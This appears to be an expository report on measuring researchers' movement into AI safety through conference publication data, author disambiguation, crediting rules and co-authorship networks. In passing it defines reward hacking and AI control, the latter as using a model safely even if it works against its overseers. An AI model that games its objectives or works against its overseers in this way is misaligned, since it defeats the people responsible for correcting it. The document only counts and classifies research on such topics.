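# What Publication Records Show About Machine Learning Researchers Moving into AI Safety

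## How publication data can show a move into safety research

AI safety research aims to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, including harm that could follow if people lost control of them. *Whose Safety?* (2026) counts 34 safety papers at the main machine learning conferences in 2020, or 0.5% of accepted papers, and 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4%. Such growth could happen because established researchers changed topic, new students entered the field, or people already in it wrote more papers each. Telling these cases apart requires looking at what each author published before.

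The field's first ideas came from outside machine learning. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace the field to the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued that a machine far more capable than people could be catastrophic for humanity. In 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* turned such worries into a technical agenda. Its five problems include reward hacking, where a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted, and scalable oversight, where people must supervise work they cannot check in full.

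Three topics now account for much of the publishing on AI safety. Alignment training means adjusting a model to behave as its developers and users intend. Interpretability means working out from a model's internal computations why it produces a given output. Safety evaluation means testing a model for dangerous abilities or harmful behaviour, often by attacking it. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), which sorts safety and reliability papers into eight categories, finds that companies concentrate on alignment and on testing and evaluation. All three topics use ordinary machine learning methods, which probably makes a move easier. A researcher who has studied the inner layers of an image classifier, for example, can try similar techniques on a language model. The overlap also makes it harder to say which papers count as safety research, so estimates depend on how a study defines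 the field.

### Five steps from papers to people

To measure a move into safety research, a researcher has to choose a corpus (a fixed set of papers), label each paper by topic, link the papers to people, put each person's papers in order of time, and apply a rule that sorts the people into groups. No published study appears to have taken all five steps for AI safety. The closest example is *The Future of NLP May Not Be at NLP Conferences* (Jurgens, 2026), which followed natural language processing (NLP) authors from their own conferences to general machine learning ones. People can change where they publish without changing what they work on, but most of the procedure carries over.

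A corpus usually consists of everything that a list of conferences and journals published between two dates. Jurgens merged six sources into a set of 141,710 papers from 23 venues, published between 2010 and 2026. Roytburg and Miller took 12 conferences from 2020 to 2025, which gave them 102,329 papers. They left out preprints, the papers that authors post online before or without peer review, for three reasons:

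- preprints have not passed review, so they may not represent who takes part in the field
- many preprints appear again at a conference, so a study could count them twice
- finding all the relevant preprints would have meant following links between papers, which would distort a study of networks.

Researchers can also build a corpus by collecting papers from particular organisations and people. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) extends an existing safety corpus with papers from individual authors and from 35 labs, including Anthropic, Redwood Research and the UK AI Security Institute. This method can pick up reports that never reach a conference. It is less suited to studying researchers who move into safety, because it favours people who already work at places known for safety and can easily miss a professor who takes up the subject in an ordinary university department.

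Any method of detecting a move into safety needs a corpus that includes papers on other subjects. Roytburg and Miller filtered their set down to 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics (the neighbouring field that studies fairness, accountability and present harms) and scored each author on those papers alone. An author with forty papers on computer vision and two on safety would be classed as purely a safety author, just like someone who had only ever worked on safety. This was not a problem for their question, which was about collaboration between safety and ethics, but their author categories cannot identify movers. The start date matters for the same reason, since a corpus that begins in 2020 omits what an author wrote in 2019.

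The next step is to use a topic classifier to decide which papers are about safety. Roytburg and Miller searched for papers that matched any of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords, then had a language model classify each match again. Jurgens gave a language model each paper's title and abstract and a long description of what counts as NLP, but not the venue name, so the model could not simply label every paper at an NLP conference as NLP. Jurgens also labelled 402 papers by hand as a check. At general machine learning conferences, 79% of the papers the model labelled as NLP were NLP (the classifier's precision), and the model found 92% of the NLP papers (its recall).

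Errors of that size may be tolerable in a count of papers, but they matter more in a person's history, because one wrong label can change the date of a first safety paper. If a classifier wrongly labels 1% of non-safety papers as safety, and the errors are independent, an author with sixty non-safety papers has about a 45% chance of having at least one mislabeled. The risk is highest for researchers with long careers, who are also the people one would expect to have moved into safety.

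Linking papers to people is hard because names are not unique. *New Author System in the ACL Anthology* (2026) reports 25 people called Yang Liu in the Anthology, the online archive of NLP papers. Jurgens joined two author records when they shared an identifier, when an author's profile on one site listed their handle on another, or when a name and its co-authors indicated a single person. This produced 320,775 distinct authors.

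A smaller difficulty is putting one person's papers in order, because many records give only a year of publication. If a researcher has one vision paper and one safety paper from the same year, the record does not show which came first. Slow review can also cause papers to be published in a different order from the one in which the researcher did the work. Preprint dates help where they exist. Otherwise the study has to treat papers from the same year as simultaneous, and state this.

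The last step sorts the authors into groups:

- A convert has an established record of non-safety papers before the first safety paper, and then publishes on safety repeatedly.
- A field-trained researcher's first research papers are already on safety.
- An occasional author has one or a few safety papers among work that stays mostly on other topics.

"Established", "repeatedly" and "mostly" all need numbers before anyone can apply these definitions. Jurgens counted authors as established in NLP if they had at least three NLP papers between 2015 and 2020 and those papers made up at least half of their output. New entrants needed three first-author NLP papers. Even a two-paper minimum would exclude nearly four in five of the 20,690 authors in Roytburg and Miller's filtered set, where only 4,564 had two or more papers. Some of the 16,126 single-paper authors were briefly involved in the field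 and others had just started, but a record that stops in 2025 does not show which.

### What the databases hold

Four databases supply most of the data. OpenAlex is a free index of research in all fields. The nonprofit OurResearch launched it in early 2022, after Microsoft announced it would end a similar service. Its founding paper, *OpenAlex* (2022), describes five kinds of record (works, authors, venues, institutions and concepts) and the links between them. Borrego and Urbano's *OpenAlex* (2025) reports that the index held 271.3 million works by November 2025. Much of its data comes from Microsoft's old index and from Crossref, an agency where publishers register their papers.

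Borrego and Urbano recommend caution with OpenAlex. They found no abstract for 40% of the works, so a topic classifier has only the title to use for those. They also found that one person's papers are often split across several profiles. Claudia Goldin, a Nobel laureate in economics, had three. In a study of researchers moving into safety, a split profile can make an experienced researcher look like a beginner. The subjects OpenAlex assigns to papers are also broad. Jurgens found that about 74% of papers fell under one subfield, "Artificial Intelligence", so anyone who studies safety has to label papers separately.

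Semantic Scholar, which the Allen Institute for AI launched in 2015, also covers all fields. *The Semantic Scholar Open Data Platform* (Kinney, Anastasiades and colleagues, 2023) describes a collection of about 205 million papers and 80 million authors as of January 2023, from more than 50 sources. The collection records who wrote each paper, where it appeared and which papers it cites. Kinney and colleagues were still adding authors' institutions then. Software decides which person each printed name refers to by grouping names that might match, scoring how alike the records in each group are, and clustering the records into people.

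Kinney and colleagues note that their system also uses numerical summaries of papers' content to identify authors. Papers on different subjects look less like one person's work, so the system is probably more likely to record an author who changes topic as two people. One of the two would then look like a newcomer who had started in safety, and a study could miss the move.

DBLP, a computer science bibliography run by the German institute Schloss Dagstuhl, has more than 8 million publications, according to dblp's *Institutions as first-class citizens*. The institute's 2025 meeting notice, *Projekttreffen SmartER Affiliations*, gives the database's main purpose as clean bibliographies for its 3.6 million authors, which are what this kind of study needs most. A sample query in *Scholarly Wikidata* (2024) shows what a DBLP record can contain: title, year, page numbers, a permanent identifier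 for the paper, each author's place in the author list and, for some authors, an ORCID (a personal number that researchers register for themselves). The staff have recently begun to record institutions as data too. The standard download has no abstracts, so Roytburg and Miller had to fetch them from Semantic Scholar, OpenAlex and OpenReview.

DBLP also has a narrower scope. Its editors accept computer science and some neighboring fields, and they choose venues by merit and importance. A physicist who moved to AI safety after ten years of publishing in physics journals may therefore look like a beginner in DBLP, while OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar should show the physics papers. Whether the physicist counts as a convert depends on the question. Someone counting the machine learning researchers who moved would leave the physicist out, but should not call the physicist field-trained either.

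Several machine learning conferences run their peer review on OpenReview. According to the site's documentation page *Fields*, an author profile lists positions and institutions with start and end dates, areas of expertise, relations to other users, and links to the person's DBLP and Google Scholar pages. A profile can show that someone began a doctorate in 2022, which a list of papers can only suggest. Jurgens identified 1,228 doctoral students with known or inferred start years, 1,010 of them through OpenReview and the rest by similar means.

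Among the 134,891 authors with at least one NLP paper in Jurgens's corpus, 97.0% had a Semantic Scholar identifier, 26.5% an OpenReview identifier and 23.1% a DBLP identifier. Researchers can therefore follow nearly all of these authors through Semantic Scholar, but can check career dates against OpenReview for only about a quarter of them.

### Adding up one year's papers

Once every paper has a label and every author has a history, the safety papers of any year divide into three parts:

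*safety papers in a year = papers by continuing safety authors + papers by established authors new to safety + papers by first-time authors*

A continuing safety author has at least one earlier safety paper. An established author new to safety has earlier papers, none of them on safety. A first-time author has no earlier papers. These groups include every safety author only if "established" covers anyone with an earlier paper. If a study sets the minimum at three earlier papers, how it classifies people with one or two affects the balance between movers and beginners.

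The convert share is the fraction of safety output credited to converts, including papers they write after their first year in the field. Dividing the middle term by the total leaves out those later papers. For example, a vision researcher who wrote a first safety paper in 2022 counts as new to safety that year and as a continuing author in every later year. The study therefore has to record how each continuing author entered safety research.

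In a hypothetical year with 100 safety papers, continuing authors wrote 50, established authors new to safety wrote 30, and first-time authors wrote 20. If only the established newcomers count as converts, the convert share is 30%. But if 20 of the 50 papers by continuing authors came from people who had moved from other topics in earlier years, the share rises to 50%. If half of the 30 papers by established newcomers came from people who never wrote on safety again, those people were occasional authors, and removing their 15 papers lowers the share to 35%. Identifying occasional authors requires several years of later data, so any figure for the most recent year or two is provisional.

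### Crediting papers with several authors

This arithmetic treats each paper as the work of one person, but most machine learning papers have several authors with different histories. A study therefore needs a crediting rule to determine whose history counts, and four such rules are common.

Under the any-author rule, a paper counts for converts if at least one of its authors is a convert. The rule is simple, but a paper can count in more than one of the three parts of the sum, so the parts add up to more than the number of papers. The convert share can also grow just because teams get larger. If one author in four is a convert and authors combine at random, a paper with four authors has a 68% chance of including at least one convert, and a paper with eight authors has a 90% chance.

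A study can look only at first authors, who in machine learning usually did most of the work and are often students, or only at last authors, who are usually the senior researchers leading the group. Jurgens ran the main analysis once with all authors and once with only first and last authors, reasoning that they probably have more influence over where a paper appears. This restriction cut the data from 90,400 author-paper records to 54,257. First and last authors should also have more influence over a paper's topic, perhaps especially last authors, who often set a group's direction.

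Equal fractional counting divides the credit for a paper evenly among its authors. Each year's credits therefore add up to the number of papers, but a supervisor and a minor contributor receive the same share. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* uses a related method for institutions, weighting each by its share of a paper's authors. For January 2020 to March 2025, it credits 438 safety and reliability papers to the academic institutions it covers and 255 to the companies.

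First-author and last-author rules also depend on correct author order in the database. In its *Q2 2026 Town Hall* (2026), the OpenAlex team reported fixing a bug that had corrupted author order. Anyone using an older copy of the data should check a sample against the papers themselves.

### Example: one safety paper with four authors

Suppose that a safety paper lists these authors, in this order:

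1. a student with no earlier paper
2. a postdoctoral researcher with five earlier papers on computer vision and none on safety
3. a researcher at a nonprofit who has published only on safety
4. a professor with sixty papers from before a turn to safety, and ten since, of which four (this one included) are on safety.

Rule A counts anyone with an earlier non-safety paper as a convert, so two of the four authors, the postdoc and the professor, are converts. Rule B also requires at least half of an author's papers since the switch to be on safety. The professor fails this test because the share is four in ten. The postdoc passes because this is their only paper since the switch, so Rule B counts one convert.

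The credit that the paper gives to converts then depends on both choices:

| Crediting rule | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|
| Any author | 100% | 100% |
| First author | 0% | 0% |
| Last author | 100% | 0% |
| Equal fractions | 50% | 25% |

The first-author row is zero because the first author is a student, and students rarely have earlier papers on any topic. A study of first authors would find few researchers who had moved from another topic, even in a field where such researchers led every lab. A study of last authors would tend to find many, since professors nearly always have a long record that began with something else. The two figures describe who does the work and who directs it, and a field could report both.

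If each author gets an equal fraction, this paper adds a quarter to the yearly sum for first-time authors (the student), a quarter for established authors new to safety (the postdoc), and half for continuing safety authors (the nonprofit researcher and the professor). Of those last two, only the nonprofit researcher was in safety from the start.

The professor is also the hardest of the four to classify. Four safety papers are enough to count as "repeated" publication, which suggests a convert, but six of the professor's ten recent papers are on other subjects, which suggests an occasional author. If a study replaced Rule B's condition with a requirement of five earlier non-safety papers and at least three safety papers, it would again find one convert among the four authors, but this time the convert would be the professor. The postdoc would need two more safety papers to qualify.

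## Growth of safety papers at machine learning conferences and who stands behind them

The AI Safety Research Tracker, a 2026 project, completed the first two of the five steps for AI safety: choosing a corpus and labelling every paper in it by topic. The corpus contains all 55,794 papers that three leading machine learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) accepted from 2019 to 2026. Because it includes papers on every subject, it could in principle show what safety authors published before they turned to safety. *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a forum post, presents the results.

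A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, read each paper's title and abstract and chose one of four classes:

- AI safety, meaning the risks of the most capable models and of misalignment (a system pursuing aims its developers did not intend)
- truthfulness, reliability and explainable AI, which tries to make a model's outputs understandable to people
- ethics and fairness
- general capabilities, which takes in the rest.

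The team then sorted the 2,328 safety papers (4.2% of the total) into 17 subdomains and scored each paper on a seven-point scale for how central safety is to it.

| Year | Safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
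| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (ICLR and ICML only) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

The last row is incomplete because NeurIPS has not yet met this year. Its workshops are scheduled for 11 to 13 December (NeurIPS, 2026). The three conferences have had similar safety shares, so 8.3% is probably a fair guide to the whole year, but the count of 999 will rise. *Whose Safety?* reports that NeurIPS accepted 5,286 papers in 2025. If it accepts as many this year and 8.3% are on safety, that would add about 440 safety papers.

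The conferences also grew, but this accounts for little of the increase. If safety papers had kept their 2019 share of acceptances, ICLR and ICML would have accepted about 40 of them in 2026, or about 180 at the 2023 share.

The post gives no precision or recall for the classifier, but the table gives an upper bound on false positives. In 2019 the model labelled only 9 of 2,701 papers as safety, so it wrongly labelled at most 0.3% of that year's papers. At the same rate, false positives would account for at most about 40 of the 999 papers labelled as safety in 2026. The true rate has probably risen since 2019, because many more papers now study the failures of language models and fall near the boundary between classes. The table gives no upper bound on the number of safety papers the model missed.

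### What the safety papers study

Interpretability is the largest subdomain, with 657 papers, followed by alignment training with 457. Adversarial robustness (keeping a model accurate when someone alters its input to fool it) has 298, and red-teaming (attacking a model on purpose to find harmful behaviour) has 286. Safeguards have 199 and scalable oversight has 164. These six subdomains make up 89% of the total.

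Far fewer papers cover topics closer to the fear of losing control of AI. Scheming and deception account for 34 papers, and AI control, which looks for ways to use a model safely even if it is working against its overseers, accounts for nine. Five papers cover model organisms, which are models that researchers train to misbehave so they can study the behaviour. Much of this work may appear elsewhere, since the team notes that a large part of safety research appears in workshops, preprints, reports and blog posts.

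Adversarial robustness was the largest safety subdomain from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023. This change affects who would count as a mover. Under the Tracker's labels, someone who studied attacks on image classifiers in 2020 and attacks on chatbots in 2024 may have been a safety author throughout. Someone who first worked on explaining the decisions of image classifiers, and later studied the inner workings of language models, would more likely have started outside the safety class and entered it with the later work. A study that used these labels would record a move only for the second person, although it is hard to argue that the second person's work changed more.

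The number of safety papers rose from 101 in 2023 to 370 in 2024. If the same people had written both years' papers, their output would have more than tripled. A senior researcher can be the last author of a dozen papers in a year, but someone has to run the experiments for each, so newcomers probably did much of the work. The counts don't distinguish established researchers from students.

### How the Tracker links papers to organisations

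To find out who produces safety papers, the team made a second pass, this time over the full text of the safety papers alone. It had four steps:

1. The team collected the full texts. This worked for all but 45 papers, all from ICML 2026, whose titles had changed between the first version and the final one.
2. A keyword search looked for names from a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. It covered the opening page, where authors give their affiliations, and the first part of the acknowledgments.
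3. A language model checked each match and decided whether it was an affiliation, an acknowledgment or only a mention. A paper that names Anthropic because it tested an Anthropic model, for example, should fall into the last group.
4. The model picked a primary organisation for the paper, meaning the one that had presumably led the work.

The fourth step follows different rules for different organisations. A company counts as primary only if its own people lead the paper, so one Google DeepMind co-author among university researchers is not enough. A fellowship programme counts as the host even if it is named only in the acknowledgments. The team says it was deliberately lax with organisations other than companies, and that Mila, an academic AI institute in Montreal, was therefore credited with some papers that its members had only co-written or mentored.

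The ranking of organisations depends heavily on how papers are assigned to them. By primary organisation, MATS (a programme that pairs early-career researchers with safety mentors) comes first with 48 papers, followed by Mila with 46 and Google DeepMind with 42. If any affiliation counts, Google DeepMind has 107 papers, OpenAI 74 and Anthropic 51. Google DeepMind was therefore the primary organisation on about two in five of the safety papers its staff worked on. Among charitable funders, authors thanked Open Philanthropy in 120 papers, the Long-Term Future Fund in 10 and the Future of Life Institute in 8.

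About 600 of the roughly 2,300 papers had a verified link to something on the list. In 2019, 5 of 9 papers had one, and in 2026, 150 of 954 did.

### Does the growth come from outside the safety field?

The Tracker's team concludes that most of the growth comes from researchers outside the organisations dedicated to safety. This holds up fairly well as a claim about papers. The yearly number of safety papers with a full text rose by 945 between 2019 and 2026, and papers with no link to the listed organisations accounted for 800 of that increase.

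Correcting for known gaps makes little difference. The team estimates that it missed about 10% of affiliations, so the 2026 figure would rise from 150 to about 167. If all 45 missing ICML papers also had a link, the total would be 212 of 999, or 21%. Linked papers would make up half of the 2026 output only if the search had missed more than two-thirds of the real links.

The fall from 56% to 16% is a poor measure of the trend because there were only nine papers in 2019, so a single paper moves that year's share by 11 percentage points. The total of about 600 leaves about 445 linked papers for 2020 to 2025, or around a third of the safety papers from those years. The linked share has still halved from that level.

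#### What the list leaves out

The list itself is a larger uncertainty, because any safety group missing from it counts as outside the field. The organisations that the post names are all North American or British, but the conferences are international. According to *AI研究格局巨變*, a report on the Taiwanese financial news site 鉅亨網, authors at institutions in mainland China contributed to 43.7% of the 5,356 papers at ICLR 2026, against 31.9% for the United States. Those figures cover all subjects. *AI safety*, from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory, covers safety alone, broadly defined, and reports that the number of articles from China grew by 365% between 2019 and 2024, against 66% for the United States. If the Tracker's list has few Chinese entries, part of the growth from "outside" may come from Chinese groups that specialise in safety.

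Safety papers also come from general universities and companies. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* ranks Google, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford as the largest producers of safety articles. Some researchers at Stanford and Carnegie Mellon have worked on safety for years, but a paper of theirs without a listed funder or programme would probably count as unlinked.

*The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, an earlier forum essay, argues that spending estimates for the field are too low because of a similar undercount. It quotes an estimate of $9.09 million for the whole field, which left out people who worked on verification, auditing or transparency for other reasons. Staff estimates can have the same gap. A commenter on *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025), which also works from a list of organisations, thought that dozens were missing.

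#### Outsiders and converts

Even with a perfect list, an author without a link to a safety organisation is not necessarily a convert. A doctoral student in an ordinary computer science department may have published only on jailbreaks (prompts that get a chatbot to break its own rules). That student is field-trained, though none of the student's papers are linked. A convert can also have linked papers. For example, a computer vision professor might receive an Open Philanthropy grant, turn to interpretability, perhaps because of the grant, and thank the funder in each paper. MATS can also take in people who have already published in another subject.

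The convert share for 2026 depends on two numbers that the Tracker does not measure:

*convert share = 0.84 × convert share among unlinked papers + 0.16 × convert share among linked papers*

If converts deserve credit for 20% of the unlinked papers and 80% of the linked ones, their overall share is 29%. If the figures are 70% and 30% instead, their overall share is 64%. Both cases fit the Tracker's counts equally well.

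The yearly table shows that the three conferences accepted only 114 safety papers from 2019 to 2022. Few people can have built an academic career on safety papers at these venues by then, so most professors listed last on safety papers in 2026 must have made their reputations with other work. They have either moved into safety or write about it occasionally. The exceptions are a small group who worked on safety early and published in workshops or online, some of whom now lead teams. We can't conclude the same about first authors, because many of them began publishing after 2022, when a student could start directly on safety.

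A follow-up study could extend the team's analysis by matching the people who wrote the 2,328 safety papers with those who wrote the other 53,466 papers in the corpus. This would reveal many earlier papers on other topics, but not those from before 2019 or from conferences on language or vision. Every safety paper in the team's public table links to its OpenReview page, and OpenReview's author profiles could supply career dates. The team plans to add preprints and forum posts and to study citations between papers.

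### Universities and companies

A different way to ask who stands behind safety research is to start from institutions and collect what their staff publish. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss and colleagues did this for five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, UC Berkeley and the University of Washington). The two projects differ in almost every choice that affects the count:

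| | *How much of ML research is about AI safety* | *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* |
|---|---|---|
| Where papers come from | Three conferences | Eleven institutions |
| Period | 2019 to mid-2026 | January 2020 to March 2025 |
| Subject of the corpus | All of machine learning | Generative AI, mostly text models |
| Preprints and company posts | Left out | Included |
| Fairness and reliability | In separate classes | Counted with safety |
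| Safety papers | 2,328 of 55,794 | 1,178 of 9,439 |

Strauss and colleagues count work that finds or reduces harm from AI, or that makes models safer or more reliable, both before and after release. They first kept every paper whose title or abstract contained a word such as "safety", "bias", "privacy", "evaluation" or "benchmarking", which removed about half of the corpus. A language model then rejected about two-thirds of what remained. Their testing category includes performance benchmarks, so a paper that measures how well a model answers questions could count here while the Tracker puts it under general capabilities. In the abstract of the version published in *IEEE Access* in 2026, they call the same 1,178 papers "AI risk and reliability papers", which is a more accurate name.

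Before adjustment, 795 of the papers came from the universities and 383 from the companies. Crediting each institution only for its share of a paper's authors cut these totals to 438 and 255. That leaves 693 of the original 1,178, and the other 41% of the credit belongs to co-authors at institutions outside the study.

Fractional credit also narrows the gap between the groups, from 2.1 university papers per company paper in the raw count to 1.7. Companies keep 67% of their raw total and universities 55%, which suggests companies write a larger share of their papers in-house. Strauss and colleagues report surprisingly little co-authorship between the two groups. *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (2026) describes the same pattern in AI preprints generally, where papers with both academic and industry authors appear at roughly a quarter to a third of the rate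 expected from random mixing.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have far more citations for their safety and reliability work than any of the six universities. Weighting the convert share by citations instead of counting papers would therefore make it depend much more on the careers of company researchers.

The split of 438 to 255 measures where authors worked when they published, not what they had studied before. A Stanford professor who came from computer vision and a Stanford student who has only worked on safety count toward the same total. Strauss and colleagues also note that academics constantly move to company labs and back, so a new affiliation is poor evidence of a new topic, since someone can take the same interpretability research from Berkeley to Anthropic.

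Company publication policies also make author histories harder to interpret. In Strauss and colleagues' sample, safety and reliability papers make up 16% of the companies' output and 12% of the universities', but company researchers do not necessarily spend more of their time on safety. Finke's *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* used a language model to classify the titles of 59 research posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind, and found that the safety share had risen at OpenAI and fallen at Anthropic. Commenters pointed out that Anthropic puts many safety posts on a separate site that the analysis did not cover, and that none of the three companies publishes most of its work on making language models more capable.

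This second habit could produce false converts. A researcher might publish on training methods at a university, then join a company and keep working on them, with an occasional safety paper. If the company publishes only the safety papers, the researcher will appear to have switched to safety, and would easily pass a rule that requires half of an author's papers since the switch to be on safety. The opposite error is possible when an employer posts its safety staff's work on its own website, because a conference corpus would miss those papers and might leave the staff with too few to count.

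## What co-authorship records show about who writes safety papers

Co-authorship records show whom safety authors work with. In a co-authorship network, each author is a point, called a node, and a link joins any two who have written a paper together. A paper with four authors creates six links and one with twenty creates 190, so a few very large teams can dominate a network unless their links carry less weight.

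A co-authorship network of safety researchers, drawn year by year, could show how people enter the field. A doctoral student whose first paper has an experienced safety researcher as last author would appear attached to an existing group. A computer vision professor who takes up interpretability with three of her own students would appear in a group of four with no link to anyone who had published on safety before. The field would probably be growing because whole labs were changing topic if most newcomers arrived in separate groups, and by recruitment if most arrived attached to existing ones.

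In a co-authorship network, an experienced vision researcher who joins a safety team as one of ten authors can look the same as a student on that team, and only their earlier papers distinguish them. The networks that researchers have drawn for AI safety so far also combine several years of papers, which hides the order in which people arrived.

### Most authors appear once

Roytburg and Miller built the larger of these networks from their filtered set of 6,442 safety and ethics papers at twelve conferences. They scored each paper by dividing the number of safety keywords it matched by the total number of safety and ethics keywords it matched. A score of 1 makes a paper pure safety, 0 makes it pure ethics, and anything in between is mixed. They then combined the scores of each author's papers to label the authors in the same way.

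| | Papers | All authors | Authors with one paper | Authors with two or more papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure safety | 2,874 (44.6%) | 9,634 (46.5%) | 8,401 (52.1%) | 1,233 (27.0%) |
| Pure ethics | 2,959 (45.9%) | 7,264 (35.1%) | 6,261 (38.8%) | 1,003 (22.0%) |
| Mixed | 609 (9.5%) | 3,792 (18.3%) | 1,464 (9.1%) | 2,328 (51.0%) |
| Total | 6,442 | 20,690 | 16,126 | 4,564 |

Roytburg and Miller report the other columns, and subtraction gives the column for authors with one paper.

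Only 22% of the authors have two or more papers. A convert has to publish on safety repeatedly, so nobody with only one paper counts as a convert on this record, though some may have other safety papers outside the twelve conferences.

The pure safety and mixed rows together contain 13,426 authors with at least one paper that matched a safety keyword, and 73% of them have only one paper in the set. A study that counted anyone with one safety paper as a mover would therefore count mostly these people. Requiring two safety papers would cut the number of authors who could qualify to between 1,233 and 3,561. The range is wide because some mixed authors have one safety paper and one ethics paper.

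One-paper authors account for a smaller share of output than of people. Every repeat author has at least two papers, so one-paper authors fill at most 64% of the places in the author lists. If the average paper had five authors, one-paper authors would fill half of those places.

#### Why the share is so high

Many of these authors have had little time to publish again. According to the yearly counts in the published version of Roytburg and Miller, 3,146 of the 6,442 papers date from 2024 or 2025. The corpus also lacks papers from ICML 2025 and NeurIPS 2025, which were not yet in the conference archives. Someone with a first safety paper at ICLR 2025 and a second at NeurIPS 2025 therefore counts as a one-paper author.

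The share of one-time authors is similar in other fields. *Fifteen Years of Learning Analytics Research* (2026) covers LAK, a conference on the use of data about students and teaching, and reports that 70.8% of its 2,033 authors published there only once. Newer authors have had less time to publish again, and the paper gives some idea of how much this matters. Of the 574 authors who first appeared between 2023 and 2025, 18% already had a second paper, compared with about 33% of earlier authors.

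Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues (2021), in *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)*, collected 786,118 AI papers from 2000 to 2020 and found 1,165,913 authors, of whom about 25% had more than one paper. That is close to the 22% in the much smaller safety and ethics set. They thought the total number of authors was implausibly high and suspected problems with the data. One likely cause is split author profiles, which create extra one-paper authors. The 22% is therefore weak evidence that safety attracts an unusual number of people who publish only briefly in the field.

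### How often safety authors work with each other

Roytburg and Miller limited their collaboration network to the 4,564 repeat authors, because including the others would have made it too sparse to analyse. They acknowledge that their conclusions may therefore fit newcomers less well. This seriously limits what the network can show about entry into the field, since it leaves out most of the recent arrivals.

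They then measured homophily, the tendency to work with similar people, as the share of links that join two authors of the same category. It was 83.1% overall, 73.5% for safety authors and 68.2% for ethics authors. If the 1,233 pure safety authors and 1,003 pure ethics authors had chosen collaborators without regard to category, about half of the links among them would have joined two people in the same category. Roytburg and Miller also shuffled the labels at random 1,000 times, and the observed figure was well above the figures from the shuffled networks.

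The study concludes that 83.1% of collaborations are between authors who focus exclusively on safety or on ethics. But more than half of the repeat authors work on both, so the meaning of this figure depends on how the study counted their collaborations.

The three percentages give a clue. Let SS be the number of links between two safety authors, EE the number between two ethics authors and SE the number between one of each. If there are only these two groups, then:

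- *safety homophily = SS / (SS + SE) = 0.735*, so SS is 2.77 times SE
- *ethics homophily = EE / (EE + SE) = 0.682*, so EE is 2.14 times SE
- *overall homophily = (2.77 + 2.14) / (2.77 + 2.14 + 1) = 0.831*.

Roytburg and Miller report exactly this figure. The same calculation works for their second network, which links papers that share an author. There, 46.5% for safety and 61.6% for ethics give the reported 71.2% overall. If they had counted links to mixed authors as a third kind, the numbers would match only by coincidence, so they must have either dropped those links or assigned each mixed author to one side. They do not say which method they used.

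If Roytburg and Miller dropped the links involving mixed authors, the 83.1% figure describes only the 2,236 pure authors. If links were spread evenly over all repeat authors, only about 24% would join two pure authors, and links between two pure authors on the same side would make up about 20% of all collaborations. The true share could be lower still, because mixed authors probably have more papers and so more links. If Roytburg and Miller instead assigned mixed authors to a side, the figure covers the whole network, but many people in it don't work exclusively on one side. In both cases, the result supports the milder claim that authors who lean towards safety tend to work with others who do the same.

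The mixed label is weak evidence about anyone's career. Someone with five safety papers is labeled mixed if one abstract contains "transparency", which is on the ethics keyword list. If papers were assigned to authors at random from the filtered set, 59% of authors with two papers would be labeled mixed, not far above the observed 51%.

The mixed group still includes any ethics researchers who moved into safety, but the pooled score does not distinguish them from researchers who moved the other way. Roytburg and Miller have made their code and filtered data public, so a follow-up study could sort each mixed author's papers by year and count the moves in each direction. It would still miss people who came to safety from the rest of machine learning.

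### How far apart the authors are

A co-authorship network can also show whether safety authors form one community or many separate groups. Roytburg and Miller counted the steps from one author to another, where each step goes from a person to one of their co-authors.

| Pairs of authors | Within 3 steps | Within 5 steps | Within 7 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two safety authors | 4.1% | 23.6% | 40.0% |
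| Two ethics authors | 2.3% | 15.0% | 29.5% |
| One of each | 1.8% | 16.9% | 33.8% |

Sixty percent of pairs of safety authors are not connected by a path of seven or fewer co-authorship links. We would expect this if many groups had taken up safety independently, but the evidence is weak because the workshops and preprints missing from the records would also lengthen or break some of the paths.

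Roytburg and Miller stress that safety and ethics authors are less connected than expected by chance, since 16.9% of safety-ethics pairs connect within five steps, compared with 21.5% when the labels are shuffled. But a safety author and an ethics author are more likely to connect within five steps than two ethics authors are. Much of the difference between the groups comes from how closely safety authors work with one another.

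The best-connected 1% of authors, about 46 people, lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics authors. In a network with shuffled labels, the top 1% lie on 52.9% of the paths, so most of the concentration comes from the general shape of the network, where a few authors have far more co-authors than the rest. Roytburg and Miller see the concentration as a sign of fragility because removing the 100 best-connected authors cuts the top 1%'s share to zero, but the same removal also cuts it to zero in both of their randomised comparison networks.

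The 46 best-connected authors would be a good place to start a study of researchers who moved into AI safety. Most probably head large research groups, and someone could read all 46 publication lists in a few days to see how many of them worked on another subject first.

### A hand-picked network of 200 papers

A group of doctoral students in the social sciences built a smaller network from 200 safety papers dated 2015 to 2025. They chose the papers by hand to represent what people in the field regard as its central works. They started with landmark papers and found more by following social media and forums and searching Google Scholar for prominent researchers. They then checked the list against four sets of recommended reading, including a Harvard syllabus and the references in a safety textbook. The network has 1,815 authors from 363 institutions.

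To keep papers with many authors from dominating the network, the students weighted each link by 1/√(n − 1), where n is the number of authors on the paper. A link from a two-author paper has a weight of 1, and a link from a ten-author paper has a weight of 1/3. They then calculated each author's betweenness centrality, which measures how often a person lies on the shortest path between two others.

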